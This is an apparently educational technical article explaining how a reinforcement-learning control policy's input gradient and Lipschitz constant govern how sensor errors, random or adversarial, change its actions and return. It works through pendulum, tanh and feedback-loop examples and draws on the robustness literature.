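# Input-gradient sensitivity of deterministic control policies, and why standard reinforcement learning does not limit it

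## What are a deterministic policy, an observation perturbation and an input gradient?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, the system responds, and each step receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, a function that takes in sensor readings and returns an action. This function is now usually a neural network. A policy is deterministic if it always returns the same action for the same reading. Many controllers for robots and drones are deterministic.

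A policy acts on sensor readings that are always slightly off. The resulting change in its action depends on how steeply the policy's output changes with its input. The input gradient, or Jacobian, is the matrix of these slopes. Standard reinforcement learning scores a policy only by the reward it collects, which does not directly limit the slopes.

### The pendulum

The usual small example is a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. In Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, a version from an open-source library of test problems, the rod starts at a random angle and the controller has 200 time steps to swing it upright and keep it there. The motor can apply a torque u of at most 2 newton-metres (N m) in either direction. Each step earns the reward

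r = −(θ² + 0.1 ω² + 0.001 u²)

where θ is the angle from upright in radians and ω is the angular velocity in radians per second. The best possible reward is zero (upright, motionless, motor off) and the worst is about −16.3. For a uniform rod of 1 kg and 1 m, gravity exerts about 5 N m when the rod is horizontal. That is more than the motor can give, so the controller has to rock the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. Near the top a much simpler rule works:

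μ(θ, ω) = −8θ − 2ω, cut off at ±2 N m

The gains of 8 and 2 are only examples. A trained policy would be a network with thousands of weights, but the same definitions would apply.

The state is the pendulum's true angle and angular velocity, the observation is the sensors' measurement of them, and the action is the torque. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) defines the return as the sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full amount. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

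The same paper introduced DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains two networks. The actor is the policy μ. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, and the algorithm adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) notes that DDPG tends to overestimate values. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) is meant to fix this. It keeps the deterministic actor but trains two critics and builds their training target from the lower of two estimates. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which studies an underwater robot that follows pipelines, gives the update rules in full.

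PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic) are two other common algorithms, and both train stochastic policies. Typically the network outputs a mean and a spread, and the controller draws its action at random from that distribution. The randomness helps the controller explore during training, but people often drop it afterwards. OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic* documentation page recommends using the mean action at test time because this tends to improve performance. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) does the same with a PPO controller. In *NFPO* (2026), which uses a relative of PPO, a real Unitree G1 humanoid moved more smoothly with the deterministic version of the policy than with the sampled one.

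*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) calls removing the training noise at deployment "switching off the noise" and treats it as common practice. The paper also proves that, when the noise acts on the policy's parameters, there are problems where the deployed policy falls short of the best deterministic one by an amount proportional to the noise. For questions about sensitivity, the deployed policy matters more than how it was trained. A policy that outputs only its mean is deterministic, and Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write μ for both a deterministic policy and the mean of a stochastic one.

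### Errors in the reading

An observation perturbation is a change δ to what the policy sees while the true state stays the same. Suppose the pendulum stands exactly upright and motionless, but the angle sensor reads 0.02 rad. The rule above then commands a torque of −0.16 N m instead of zero, and the rod responds to it from its true position. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) bases its framework on this separation. An adversary replaces the state s with a false reading ν(s), the policy acts on ν(s), and the environment moves on from s. The paper's example is a car that steers by a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

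A heavier or longer rod changes the system itself, while the sensors remain accurate. Zhang and colleagues leave such cases to the separate theory of robust Markov decision processes.

Random noise in the sensor changes from one reading to the next. With angle errors of up to 0.02 rad, the torque jitters by up to 0.16 N m around its proper value, but much of this jitter averages out in the rod's motion because it keeps changing sign. A constant bias does not average out, and it shifts the angle at which the pendulum comes to rest. If the sensor always reads 0.02 rad too high, gravity and the motor balance when 5θ = 8(θ + 0.02). This gives θ ≈ −0.053 rad, which is nearly three times the sensor's error and on the other side of upright.

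A deliberately chosen error is the one that does the most damage by some stated measure. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) gives two such measures, the return lost over the whole run and, when that is too hard to compute, the change in the action at each step. Finding this error is useful even if nobody is attacking the system, because it measures how bad an error of a given size could be.

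Observation errors chosen by an attacker can lower a policy's score far more than random errors. Zhang and colleagues trained a PPO policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The policy scored about 3,168 with exact observations and 2,915 with random errors, a drop well within the spread between episodes. It scored 734 under the strongest attack with errors of the same maximum size.

### The size of an error and the slope of a policy

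A norm measures the size of an error δ by combining its components into a single number. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared components. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the components. For δ = (0.03, 0.04), the ℓ2 norm is 0.05 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.04. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size of δ considered, in a stated norm. If the angle and the velocity are both wrong by 0.02, the error is within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 but exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 0.02, because its ℓ2 norm is about 0.028.

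The Jacobian J has one row for each component of the action and one column for each component of the observation. For the pendulum rule, it is the single row J = (−8, −2) while the torque is within its limits. When the torque is at a limit, small changes in the reading have no effect, so J = (0, 0). J contains derivatives with respect to the observation, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The two are easy to confuse because both are loosely called the "policy gradient".

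A small error δ changes the action by roughly Jδ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, the worst case occurs when both errors are 0.02 in size and have the same sign, which shifts the torque by 8 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.20 N m. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.02, the worst-case shift is 0.02 × √68, or about 0.16 N m.

The Jacobian describes the policy at one point. A Lipschitz constant covers a region: it is the smallest L for which

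‖μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of observations in that region. A local constant refers to a small neighbourhood and a global one to all possible inputs. For the pendulum rule the local constant in the ℓ2 norm is √68 ≈ 8.2 near upright and 0 well inside the region where the torque sits at its limit. The global constant is the largest of the local ones, 8.2.

The rule μ(θ) = −2 tanh(100θ) is more aggressive and applies almost full torque as soon as the pendulum leans. Its slope at upright has magnitude 200, so an error of 0.01 rad there produces a torque of magnitude 1.5 N m instead of zero. At θ = 0.1 rad the function is practically flat. The global Lipschitz constant of 200 is therefore correct but greatly overstates the policy's sensitivity at most inputs. A rule that jumped straight from +2 to −2 would have no finite Lipschitz constant. Steep changes also occur in practice.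 The unconstrained network that Barbara and colleagues trained on pendulum swing-up has sharp boundaries in its action map, across which the torque flips sign.

In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) conclude from the local-global distinction that one global limit cannot suit every region of the input space, and that imposing it can keep training from reaching the best policy.

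### Units and normalisation

The 8 in the pendulum's Jacobian is in newton-metres per radian. With the angle in degrees, the same policy has a slope of 0.14 newton-metres per degree. The 2 is in newton-metres per (radian per second), so using a single ε for both components means comparing quantities that have no common scale.

Lillicrap and colleagues found that mixed units hindered learning, so they normalised each component to zero mean and unit variance. Normalisation also changes the gradient. Suppose the standard deviations in the training data are 0.1 rad for the angle and 2 rad/s for the velocity. In normalised units the Jacobian becomes (−0.8, −4). The velocity now has the steeper slope, although the policy's behaviour is unchanged. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 in these units allows an error of 0.005 rad in the angle and 0.1 rad/s in the velocity.

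The physical size of a published budget depends on how the observations or the noise were scaled. Zhang and colleagues apply ε to normalised observations in their simulated robot tasks, with values for DDPG from 0.05 for a walking robot to 1.5 for a reaching arm. Ahn and colleagues add noise to the raw observations but scale each component of it to the spread of the readings under an unmodified policy. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the score of a DDPG policy that balanced a pole on a cart fell from a perfect 1,000 to 92 under a budget of 0.3. The sensor error that 0.3 represents there depends on how much the readings varied in the data used for normalisation. If most of those readings came from a well-balanced pole, the physical error could be quite small.

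Gymnasium gives the policy cos θ, sin θ and the angular velocity instead of the angle θ itself. The angle jumps from π to −π as the pendulum passes the bottom, while its sine and cosine change continuously. The squares of an angle's sine and cosine always add up to 1, so an error that moves the cosine from 1 to 1.02 and leaves the sine at 0 produces a reading that no real pendulum could give. A direction like this, along which the training data do not vary, is an off-data direction, and the Jacobian still includes the policy's slope along it.

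### Three meanings of "smooth"

The literature uses "smooth" to mean low sensitivity to the input, low oscillation over time or, as in mathematics generally, differentiability. Here it has the first meaning, and a smooth policy is one with a small Lipschitz constant.

Oscillation in the action depends on the pendulum's motion and the sensor noise as well as on the policy. Ahn and colleagues write the rate of change of the action as J(ds/dt + de/dt), where J is the policy's input gradient, s the state and e the sensor noise. Even a very steep policy gives a steady torque if the rod stands still and the sensor has no noise, while a gentle policy gives an oscillating torque when the rod swings fast. Ahn and colleagues call low sensitivity in all directions spatial smoothness, and low sensitivity along the path that the system follows temporal smoothness.

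Differentiability also does not determine how steep a rule is. The rule −2 tanh(100θ) is infinitely differentiable, but its slope reaches a magnitude of 200. The linear rule with its cut-off is never steeper than 8.2, even though it has corners where it is not differentiable.

The common measure of oscillation comes from Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. They record the action signal, split it into its frequencies with a Fourier transform, and compute

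Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) × Σ Mᵢ fᵢ

where Mᵢ is the amplitude at frequency fᵢ, n is the number of frequency components and f_s is the sampling frequency. Lower is smoother. Take a controller that acts 20 times a second for ten seconds, which gives 100 components. A torque that swings with amplitude 1 at 1 Hz scores 0.001. The same swing at 8 Hz scores 0.008, and halving its amplitude halves the score. The Jacobian appears nowhere in the formula, so a steep policy can score well on a calm run with exact sensors.

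A low score also does not mean good control. On the pendulum, with 11 trained agents per algorithm, Mysore and colleagues report scores (multiplied by 1,000) of 47.6 for DDPG, 43.9 for TD3, 9.32 for SAC and 9.29 for PPO. By this measure PPO is about as smooth as SAC, but its average return was −669, compared with −140 for SAC. Many of PPO's smooth torque signals therefore probably came from controllers that had not learned the task.

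Mysore and colleagues warn that scores from different problems may not be comparable. Scores for the same problem in different papers may not be comparable either. Ahn and colleagues give SAC on the pendulum a score of 0.984, about a hundred times the 0.00932 of the 2020 paper, at a similar return of −149. The two groups used successive versions of the environment, but Gymnasium lists no difference in behaviour between them. Training settings may account for some of the gap, but a factor of a hundred looks more like the two groups scaled the amplitudes differently.

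## How does the input gradient determine how far the action moves?

The first-order Taylor expansion of the policy gives Jδ as an estimate of the change in the action. The derivation also shows how large the estimate's error can be.

Let s be the exact reading and s + δ the reading that the policy receives. Move along the straight line from one to the other, with t running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the action at s + tδ changes at the rate J(s + tδ)δ. Adding up these changes gives the total exactly:

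μ(s + δ) − μ(s) = ∫₀¹ J(s + tδ) δ dt

The total therefore depends on the average slope along the line. If the slope hardly varies on the way, J(s) can stand in for the average, which gives

μ(s + δ) = μ(s) + J(s)δ + r

where r is a remainder. Suppose that moving the observation by a distance h never changes J by more than βh. The integral then gives

‖r‖ ≤ (β/2) ‖δ‖²

Halving the error halves the linear term but quarters the bound on the remainder, so the linear term dominates once the error is small enough. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), a paper on selecting input features, proves this bound for a function with a single output. The same steps work for a vector of actions.

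*InsertAnything* (2026), which trains a robot to insert parts, uses the linear estimate for the mean of a Gaussian policy. The spread of that policy's actions does not depend on the observation, so an observation error shifts only the mean. The estimate describes the network's output before clipping and smoothing, so J can differ between the network and the whole controller.

### The worst error under each budget

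With one action, J is a single row, the gradient g. The linear change g·δ equals ‖g‖₂ ‖δ‖₂ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradient and the error. Under an ℓ2 budget it is largest when the two line up:

δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂, which changes the action by ε‖g‖₂

With several actions, the matrix J maps the ball of possible errors to an ellipsoid of action changes. Its longest half-axis, which is the largest of these changes, has length εσ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of J. The error that produces this change is δ = εv₁, where v₁ is the first right singular vector of J, the unit vector that J stretches the most.

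A policy with two sensors and two motors might have a J with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1). Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the worst error is 0.071 on both sensors with the same sign, which moves the first motor's action by 0.28 and does not move the second's. If the two errors have opposite signs, only the second motor's action moves, by 0.14. These movements are the singular values of J, 2.83 and 1.41, multiplied by the budget.

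Under an ℓ∞ budget, each sensor can be wrong by up to ε independently of the others. For one action, each term gᵢδᵢ in the sum reaches its maximum separately, when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ:

δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ), which changes the action by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|)

When a policy outputs several actions, this formula gives the worst change in each one separately. In the two-motor example, these changes are 0.4 and 0.2. The first occurs when the input errors have equal signs and the second when they have opposite signs, so no single error produces both. The worst ℓ2 change of the whole action vector under an ℓ∞ budget therefore has no equally simple formula.

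*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule for a function with one output. To first order, the largest output change that an input error of norm ε can cause is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, the largest absolute value, so if the limit is on the sum of the absolute sensor errors, the worst case puts all the error on the sensor with the steepest slope.

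The gap between an ℓ∞ and an ℓ2 budget of the same ε grows with the number of inputs. In d dimensions, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball lie ε√d from its centre. For a simulated humanoid with 376 inputs, an error within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 can therefore have an ℓ2 length of 0.97. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) adjust for this when they attack policies that play Atari games. They set the ℓ2 budget to ε√d and the ℓ1 budget to εd, so that each budget, like the ℓ∞ budget of ε, is exactly large enough for an error of ε on every pixel.

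### A worked example

Take a policy with two inputs and one action:

μ(s) = tanh(3s₁ − 4s₂)

Many actors end in a tanh, which keeps the action between −1 and 1. For example, an actor might output the action tanh(z), where z = 3s₁ − 4s₂. Its gradient with respect to the state s is (3, −4) multiplied by 1 − tanh²(z), the slope of the tanh at z. At s = 0 that slope is 1, so the gradient has an ℓ2 norm of 5 and an ℓ1 norm of 7.

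| z | Budget | Worst error δ | Linear estimate | Exact worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ℓ2, 0.1 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | 0.462 |
| 0 | ℓ∞, 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 | 0.604 |
| 2 | ℓ2, 0.1 | (−0.06, 0.08) | 0.035 | 0.059 |
| 2 | ℓ∞, 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.049 | 0.102 |
| 2 | ℓ2, 0.4 | (−0.24, 0.32) | 0.141 | 0.964 |

At z = 0 the linear estimates are somewhat too high, because the tanh flattens out on both sides. At z = 2 the action is 0.964 and the slope of the tanh has fallen to 0.07. The linear estimate is then too low for an error that pushes z down to 1.5, because the curve is steeper there, while an error that pushes z up has little effect. To first order, δ and −δ move the action equally far, and the difference between them comes only from the curvature.

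The integral accounts for the gap because, along the worst line from z = 2, the action's slope rises from 0.35 at the start to 0.90 at the end. The slope averages 0.59, and 0.59 × 0.1 gives the exact change of 0.059. The remainder bound also holds here. Within this ball, β is about 8.2, so the remainder is at most 0.041 and the action can change by at most 0.076.

With a budget of 0.4, the same policy can go from nearly full action to none, a change almost seven times the linear estimate. The gap is wider at z = 5, where an error of length 1 also removes the action entirely but the linear estimate is only 0.0009. A moderate error can therefore undo a saturated output even though the Jacobian there is small.

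### Random errors

A random error rarely points in the worst direction. Let u be a direction drawn uniformly in d dimensions. Its squared components add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the cross terms average zero. The average of (g·u)² is then ‖g‖₂²/d. For an error of length ε, the typical (root-mean-square) change in one action is

ε‖g‖₂ / √d

which is smaller than the worst case by a factor of √d. For the humanoid's 376 numbers the factor is about 19. If the worst error of a given length moves a joint's torque by 1 N m, a random one of the same length typically moves it by about 0.05. About one random direction in a hundred gives more than 2.6 times the typical change, which is still only 13% of the worst case. With the pendulum's two readings, angle and velocity, the factor is just 1.4.

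Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain that the inputs' contributions add up when an error is deliberately chosen and partly cancel when it is random. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) works through a linear classifier with d = 2,500 inputs, so √d is 50. The classifier withstands random noise at least 15 times larger than the smallest error that changes its answer. This ratio is below 50 partly because the noise is measured at the level where about one random error in a hundred changes the answer.

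The factor of √d holds for a single action, or when one direction accounts for nearly all of J's steepness. With k actions, it can fall to √(d/k) if J is equally steep in k independent directions. For a humanoid with 17 motors, the factor can therefore be as low as 4.7 instead of 19, so random noise can move the action a much larger fraction of the worst-case distance.

The comparison also assumes that both errors have the same total length. In practice, each sensor usually has its own noise level, so the total error grows as sensors are added. If every reading has independent noise with standard deviation τ, the typical change in one action is τ‖g‖₂ regardless of the number of sensors, so extra readings do not reduce the effect of noise in the readings that the action depends on.

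Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst-case change in the action is ε‖g‖₁. If every reading is wrong by ε with a random sign, the typical change is ε‖g‖₂. The ratio of the worst-case change to the typical one is √d when all the slopes are equally large and close to 1 when a single sensor dominates. For the tanh policy at z = 0, it is 7/5.

Large networks start training with many slopes of similar size. Standard initialisation gives a neuron with d inputs weights of about 1/√d each. Their absolute values add up to about √d, so under a fixed ℓ∞ budget the worst-case change in the neuron's output grows with the number of inputs, while the change from a random perturbation stays about the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same worst-case growth occurs in commonly used deep image classifiers at the start of training, almost regardless of architecture. In their experiments it persisted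 after ordinary training. A controller that works from camera images is probably more exposed to this effect than one that reads joint angles, because it has many more inputs.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, study errors between random and worst-case by finding the worst error within a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input. The shortest error in the subspace that changes the classifier's answer is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest in the whole input space. When m is 1% of d, this factor is only 10, so an attacker who controls a small random subspace can still be quite effective. The result requires the boundary between classes to be nearly flat. Its bounds are also wide for a single random direction, although measurements on real image networks agree well with the theory.

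A real group of sensors is not a random subspace. The four readings with the steepest slopes may account for most of ‖g‖₂, in which case an attacker who controls only those four can move the action almost as far as one who controls the whole input.

### Kinks and ripples

The remainder bound requires a slope that changes gradually, but the slope of a ReLU network changes abruptly. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so the network consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks. The linear estimate is exact within each piece. Huang and colleagues note that deep networks often learn surprisingly large pieces, which helps explain why attacks based on a linear estimate work as well as they do.

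Across a kink the estimate can fail completely. Take the policy

μ(s) = 10 × max(0, s − 0.05)

At s = 0 the example policy's slope is zero, yet an error of 0.1 changes the action by 0.5. No finite β exists, because the slope jumps from 0 to 10 at one point. The integral still gives the correct change in action, because the slope is undefined only where the line crosses isolated kinks. A weaker bound on the remainder also holds. The remainder is at most the length of the error times the largest difference between J(s) and the slopes along the line, which here is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

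At a kink there is no single slope. The usual replacement is the Clarke generalised Jacobian, which contains the limits of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of those limits. For max(0, s) at zero, this is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Software still returns one number, which can lie outside this set. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) gives an example in which the function x is written as 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The true slope is 1 everywhere, but the PyTorch library sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0 and so returns 2 at x = 0. The paper also proves that for almost every choice of weights, the software returns a member of the generalised Jacobian.

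Fast ripples cause the opposite problem, a large gradient with almost no effect on the action. For example, adding a ripple of 0.001 sin(100,000θ) N m to a pendulum controller adds 100 N m per radian to its slope at θ = 0. For an angle error of 0.02 rad, the linear estimate of the ripple's effect is 2 N m, the full torque of the motor, but the actual effect is at most 0.001 N m.

A ripple can also hide a slope. Near upright and at zero velocity, the pendulum rule from before is −8θ. Add a slower ripple to it:

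μ(θ) = −8θ + 0.001 sin(8,000θ)

At θ = 0 the two slopes cancel and the Jacobian is zero, but an error of 0.02 rad still changes the torque by 0.16 N m, give or take 0.001. At other angles the slope reaches −16, twice the average slope of −8 over an error of that size. The gradient accurately predicts the change in torque only for errors much smaller than the length of one ripple, about 0.0008 rad.

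Trained networks have slopes that fluctuate over short distances. *SmoothGrad* (2017) measures an image classifier's gradient along a short path between two images that look the same to a person. The partial derivatives fluctuate strongly along this path, and the paper attributes much of this to "essentially meaningless local variations". To reduce the fluctuations, it averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. For the rippled pendulum rule, this average is almost exactly −8 at a noise level of 0.01 rad.

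Finite differences are a simpler check. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) describes how to estimate a policy's Jacobian this way, by moving one component of the observation by a small step and dividing the change in each action by the step. For measuring sensitivity to sensor error, a step about as large as the error is more informative than the tiny step normally used to approximate the true derivative. On the rippled rule, a step of 0.02 rad gives a slope within 0.05 of −8, while a step of 0.00001 rad gives a slope of nearly zero.

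Experiments are needed to determine how often ordinary policies run into these failures at realistic error sizes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms can dominate for any error of finite size, but the first-order term dominated in their experiments on image classifiers. It may be less dominant in control policies, since many saturate their outputs or switch sharply between extremes.

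### Searching for the largest change

To avoid relying on the linear estimate, one can look for the largest action change directly:

M(s, ε) = the maximum of ‖μ(s + δ) − μ(s)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Zhang and colleagues base one of their attacks, the maximal action difference attack, on this idea. It needs only the policy, whereas many earlier attacks also needed a critic. The false readings allowed for each true state s form a set B(s) around it. This set doesn't have to be a ball and can instead match the known error of each sensor.

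Barbara and colleagues equate this maximisation with computing the policy's local Lipschitz constant, L, but the two quantities are closely related rather than identical. Every pair of points in the ball satisfies the Lipschitz inequality, including the pair that gives M, so M/ε is at most L. L can be larger because it covers all pairs of points in the ball, while the search fixes one point at s. Jordan and Dimakis show that L is the largest norm of the generalised Jacobian anywhere in the region, whichever norms are used. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, states the simpler result that, for a smooth function with one output on a convex region such as a ball, L is the largest gradient norm.

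For the tanh policy at z = 2 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, M/ε is 0.59 and L is 0.90. For the rippled pendulum rule with a budget of 0.02 rad, M/ε is about 8 and L is about 16. M better measures how far an error centred on the true reading can move the action. As ε shrinks, M/ε and L both approach the largest singular value of J(s), as long as the slope varies continuously around s.

The search is usually projected gradient ascent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the action change fastest and moves the result back into the ball if it has left. The error it finds lies in the ball, so M is at least as large as the action change that error causes. A small result doesn't put an upper limit on M, because the search may have missed a larger change elsewhere in the ball.

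A gradient-based search can miss a large change in the action when the tanh saturates. At z = 10, the tanh is so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds its slope to exactly zero. The search then has no direction to follow, even though an input error of length 2 would bring the action to zero. Ripples stop the search at the first small crest. On a ReLU network, the search may start on a flat piece and never reach the steep one next to it.

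In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) measure this problem in image classifiers as γ, the largest gap between the true loss and its linear estimate within the ball. The loss can change by no more than the linear term plus γ. In networks trained against weak attacks, with one or two search steps, γ was around 10, compared with around 0.1 in networks trained against attacks with four or more steps. The networks trained against weak attacks had learned a highly convoluted loss surface, on which a short gradient search finds little even though harmful errors exist.

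A weak search can even make the less robust of two networks look better. In one of Qin and colleagues' tests, a network with standard adversarial training kept 56.8% accuracy under a weak attack, against 54.2% for a network trained to have a more linear loss. Under the strongest attack, the figures were 48.8% and 51.1%.

More steps and several random starting points make a search more reliable, but they don't prove its result, and the same is true of a search for γ. Finding an exact answer generally takes a lot of computation. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of every ReLU network well for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. The possible error factor grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Their exact method can take exponential time, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper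 bound.

### Discrete actions

Some policies choose from a short list of actions, such as "up", "down" or "stay". A common type, the deep Q-network (DQN), computes a score for each action and picks the action with the highest score. A small error in the input usually leaves the choice unchanged, but a slightly larger one can switch it to a different action. The derivative of the chosen action with respect to the input is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switching points.

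Huang and colleagues had this problem when they attacked DQN policies, because their method could not use a gradient of zero. They converted the scores into smooth weights with a softmax function and took the gradient of those weights, while the policy still chose the action with the highest score. Changes of 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 were often enough to halve the game score of the policies they tested.

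The margin between the scores determines how large an error has to be. Let m be the lead of the best action over a rival, and g the gradient of that lead with respect to the observation. To first order, the rival catches up when the error reaches

m / ‖g‖₂ under an ℓ2 budget, or m / ‖g‖₁ under an ℓ∞ budget

Scores that change quickly with the input don't by themselves make the choice of action sensitive, because an error that raises the top two scores equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. The second-highest-scoring action is also not always the one that overtakes the best at the smallest error. Suppose the best action scores 2.0 and the second 1.8, and the gap between them closes by 1 per unit of error. An error of 0.2 is needed to swap them. A third action that scores only 1.5 overtakes the best at an error of 0.05 if its gap closes ten times as fast.

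A saturated continuous policy behaves in much the same way. Near the sharp boundaries of Barbara and colleagues' unconstrained pendulum controller, the distance to the boundary matters more than the local slope. For the tanh policy, z serves as the margin. At z = 2, an ℓ2 error of 2/5 = 0.4 is enough to bring the action to zero. Dividing the action (0.964) by its slope (0.353) would give a distance of 2.7 instead.

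## When does a changed action turn into lost performance?

The same change in an action can have almost no effect on performance in one situation and make a robot fall over in another. Much depends on the steps that follow, because a wrong action moves the system to a different state, and the controller's next reading starts from that state and adds its own error.

### An error inside a feedback loop

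Take a system whose state is a single number, such as a cart's distance from a target at 0. Each action adds to the state, and the controller pushes back in proportion to its reading:

s′ = s + a, with a = −k(s + δ)

The gain k is the size of the policy's input gradient. Together the two equations give

s′ = (1 − k)s − kδ

With exact readings, each step multiplies the cart's displacement from the target by 1 − k, so the displacement shrinks toward zero for any k between 0 and 2. If k is between 1 and 2, the cart overshoots at each step and approaches the target from alternating sides.

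A constant error moves the resting point to s = −δ whatever k is, because the controller stops pushing only when its reading s + δ is zero. An error that switches between +δ and −δ at every step makes the cart oscillate with amplitude kδ/(2 − k). Independent random errors with standard deviation δ give the position a standard deviation of δ√(k/(2 − k)). In multiples of δ:

| Gain k | Constant error | Alternating error | Random errors |
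|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 19 | 4.4 |

Gains of 0.1 and 1.9 both shrink a displacement by 10% per step. The slope is 19 times larger at 1.9, but an alternating error of size δ produces an oscillation 361 times larger, because the cart overshoots on every step and each new error adds to the overshoot. The first wrong action moves the cart by only 1.9δ, and the oscillation takes 22 steps to reach 90% of its full size.

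The worst error therefore depends on the loop as well as the policy. If the error is at most ε, the worst error at k = 0.5 is constant and holds the cart ε away from the target. At k = 1.9, the worst error alternates in sign and makes the cart swing by 19ε.

For a larger system near a steady state, a deviation e from that state follows

e′ = (A + BJ)e + BJδ

where A describes how the state affects the next state and B how the action does. J appears twice. It turns sensor errors into wrong actions, and it also decides whether deviations fade or grow. Reducing J weakens both effects. On the pendulum, an angle gain below about 5 N m per radian lets the rod fall over even with perfect sensors.

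### The cost of one changed action

The cost of a single wrong action is the drop that it causes in Q(s, a), meaning here the true return and not the critic's estimate of it. Let Δa be the change that an observation error causes. To second order,

Q(s, μ(s) + Δa) ≈ Q(s, μ(s)) + g·Δa + ½ ΔaᵀHΔa

where g is the gradient of Q with respect to the action and H is its matrix of second derivatives.

If μ(s) is the best action and lies within the motor's limits, g is zero and the loss is ½ Δaᵀ(−H)Δa. Halving the change in the action then quarters the loss. At a limit, Q may still be increasing towards actions the motor cannot produce. In that case g is not zero, and the loss shrinks only in proportion to the change. If the policy was not choosing the best action, an error can improve the return.

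The direction of an action change matters because Q can curve much more sharply along one action than another. In the two-motor example from the previous section, the error that changed the action most moved the first motor by 0.28, while another error of the same length moved the second by 0.14. Suppose Q has a curvature of −1 along the first motor's action and −100 along the second's. The larger movement lowers Q by about 0.04, and the smaller one lowers it by about 1.0, which is 25 times as much.

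An attacker who knows Q can use this. Since Δa ≈ Jδ, a small error δ changes Q by about (Jᵀg)·δ, so the most harmful direction is opposite to Jᵀg. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this type of attack against a SAC policy. An earlier version of the method evaluated the action as if the false reading were the true state. Zhang and colleagues identified this mistake, and their corrected version, which evaluates the action in the true state, was more successful. When g is zero, this first-order attack has no direction to follow, although the curvature of Q may still make some errors harmful.

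Errors usually continue after the first step, and Q leaves that out. For a system without randomness, the total loss from a sequence of errors is exactly

Σ γ^t [Q(s_t, μ(s_t)) − Q(s_t, μ(s_t + δ_t))]

where s_t are the states that the system visits while the errors are present. On the cart at k = 1.9, with a reward of −s² and γ close to 1, one error that arrives while the cart is at rest on the target costs 19δ². Once the alternating error has built up its full swing, each further error costs 361δ². The errors are the same size, but they now hit a cart that is already far from the target.

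The sum also connects the Lipschitz constant to the return. If Q changes by at most L_Q per unit of action and the policy has Lipschitz constant L, each term is at most L_Q L ε, and the total loss is at most

L_Q L ε / (1 − γ)

Halving L halves this limit if L_Q stays the same. However, L_Q is rarely known, and it also changes with the policy, because Q depends on the policy's later actions.

### A decision process with false readings

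To study the worst case over a whole run, Zhang and colleagues define the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It has the states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus a set B(s) of false readings that the adversary may choose from when the true state is s. The reward and next state still depend on the true state and the action taken. The adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

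For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is itself an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's "action" is the false reading and its reward is the negative of the controller's. For a deterministic policy, the value Ṽ under the worst adversary satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the expected value of r + γṼ(s′)

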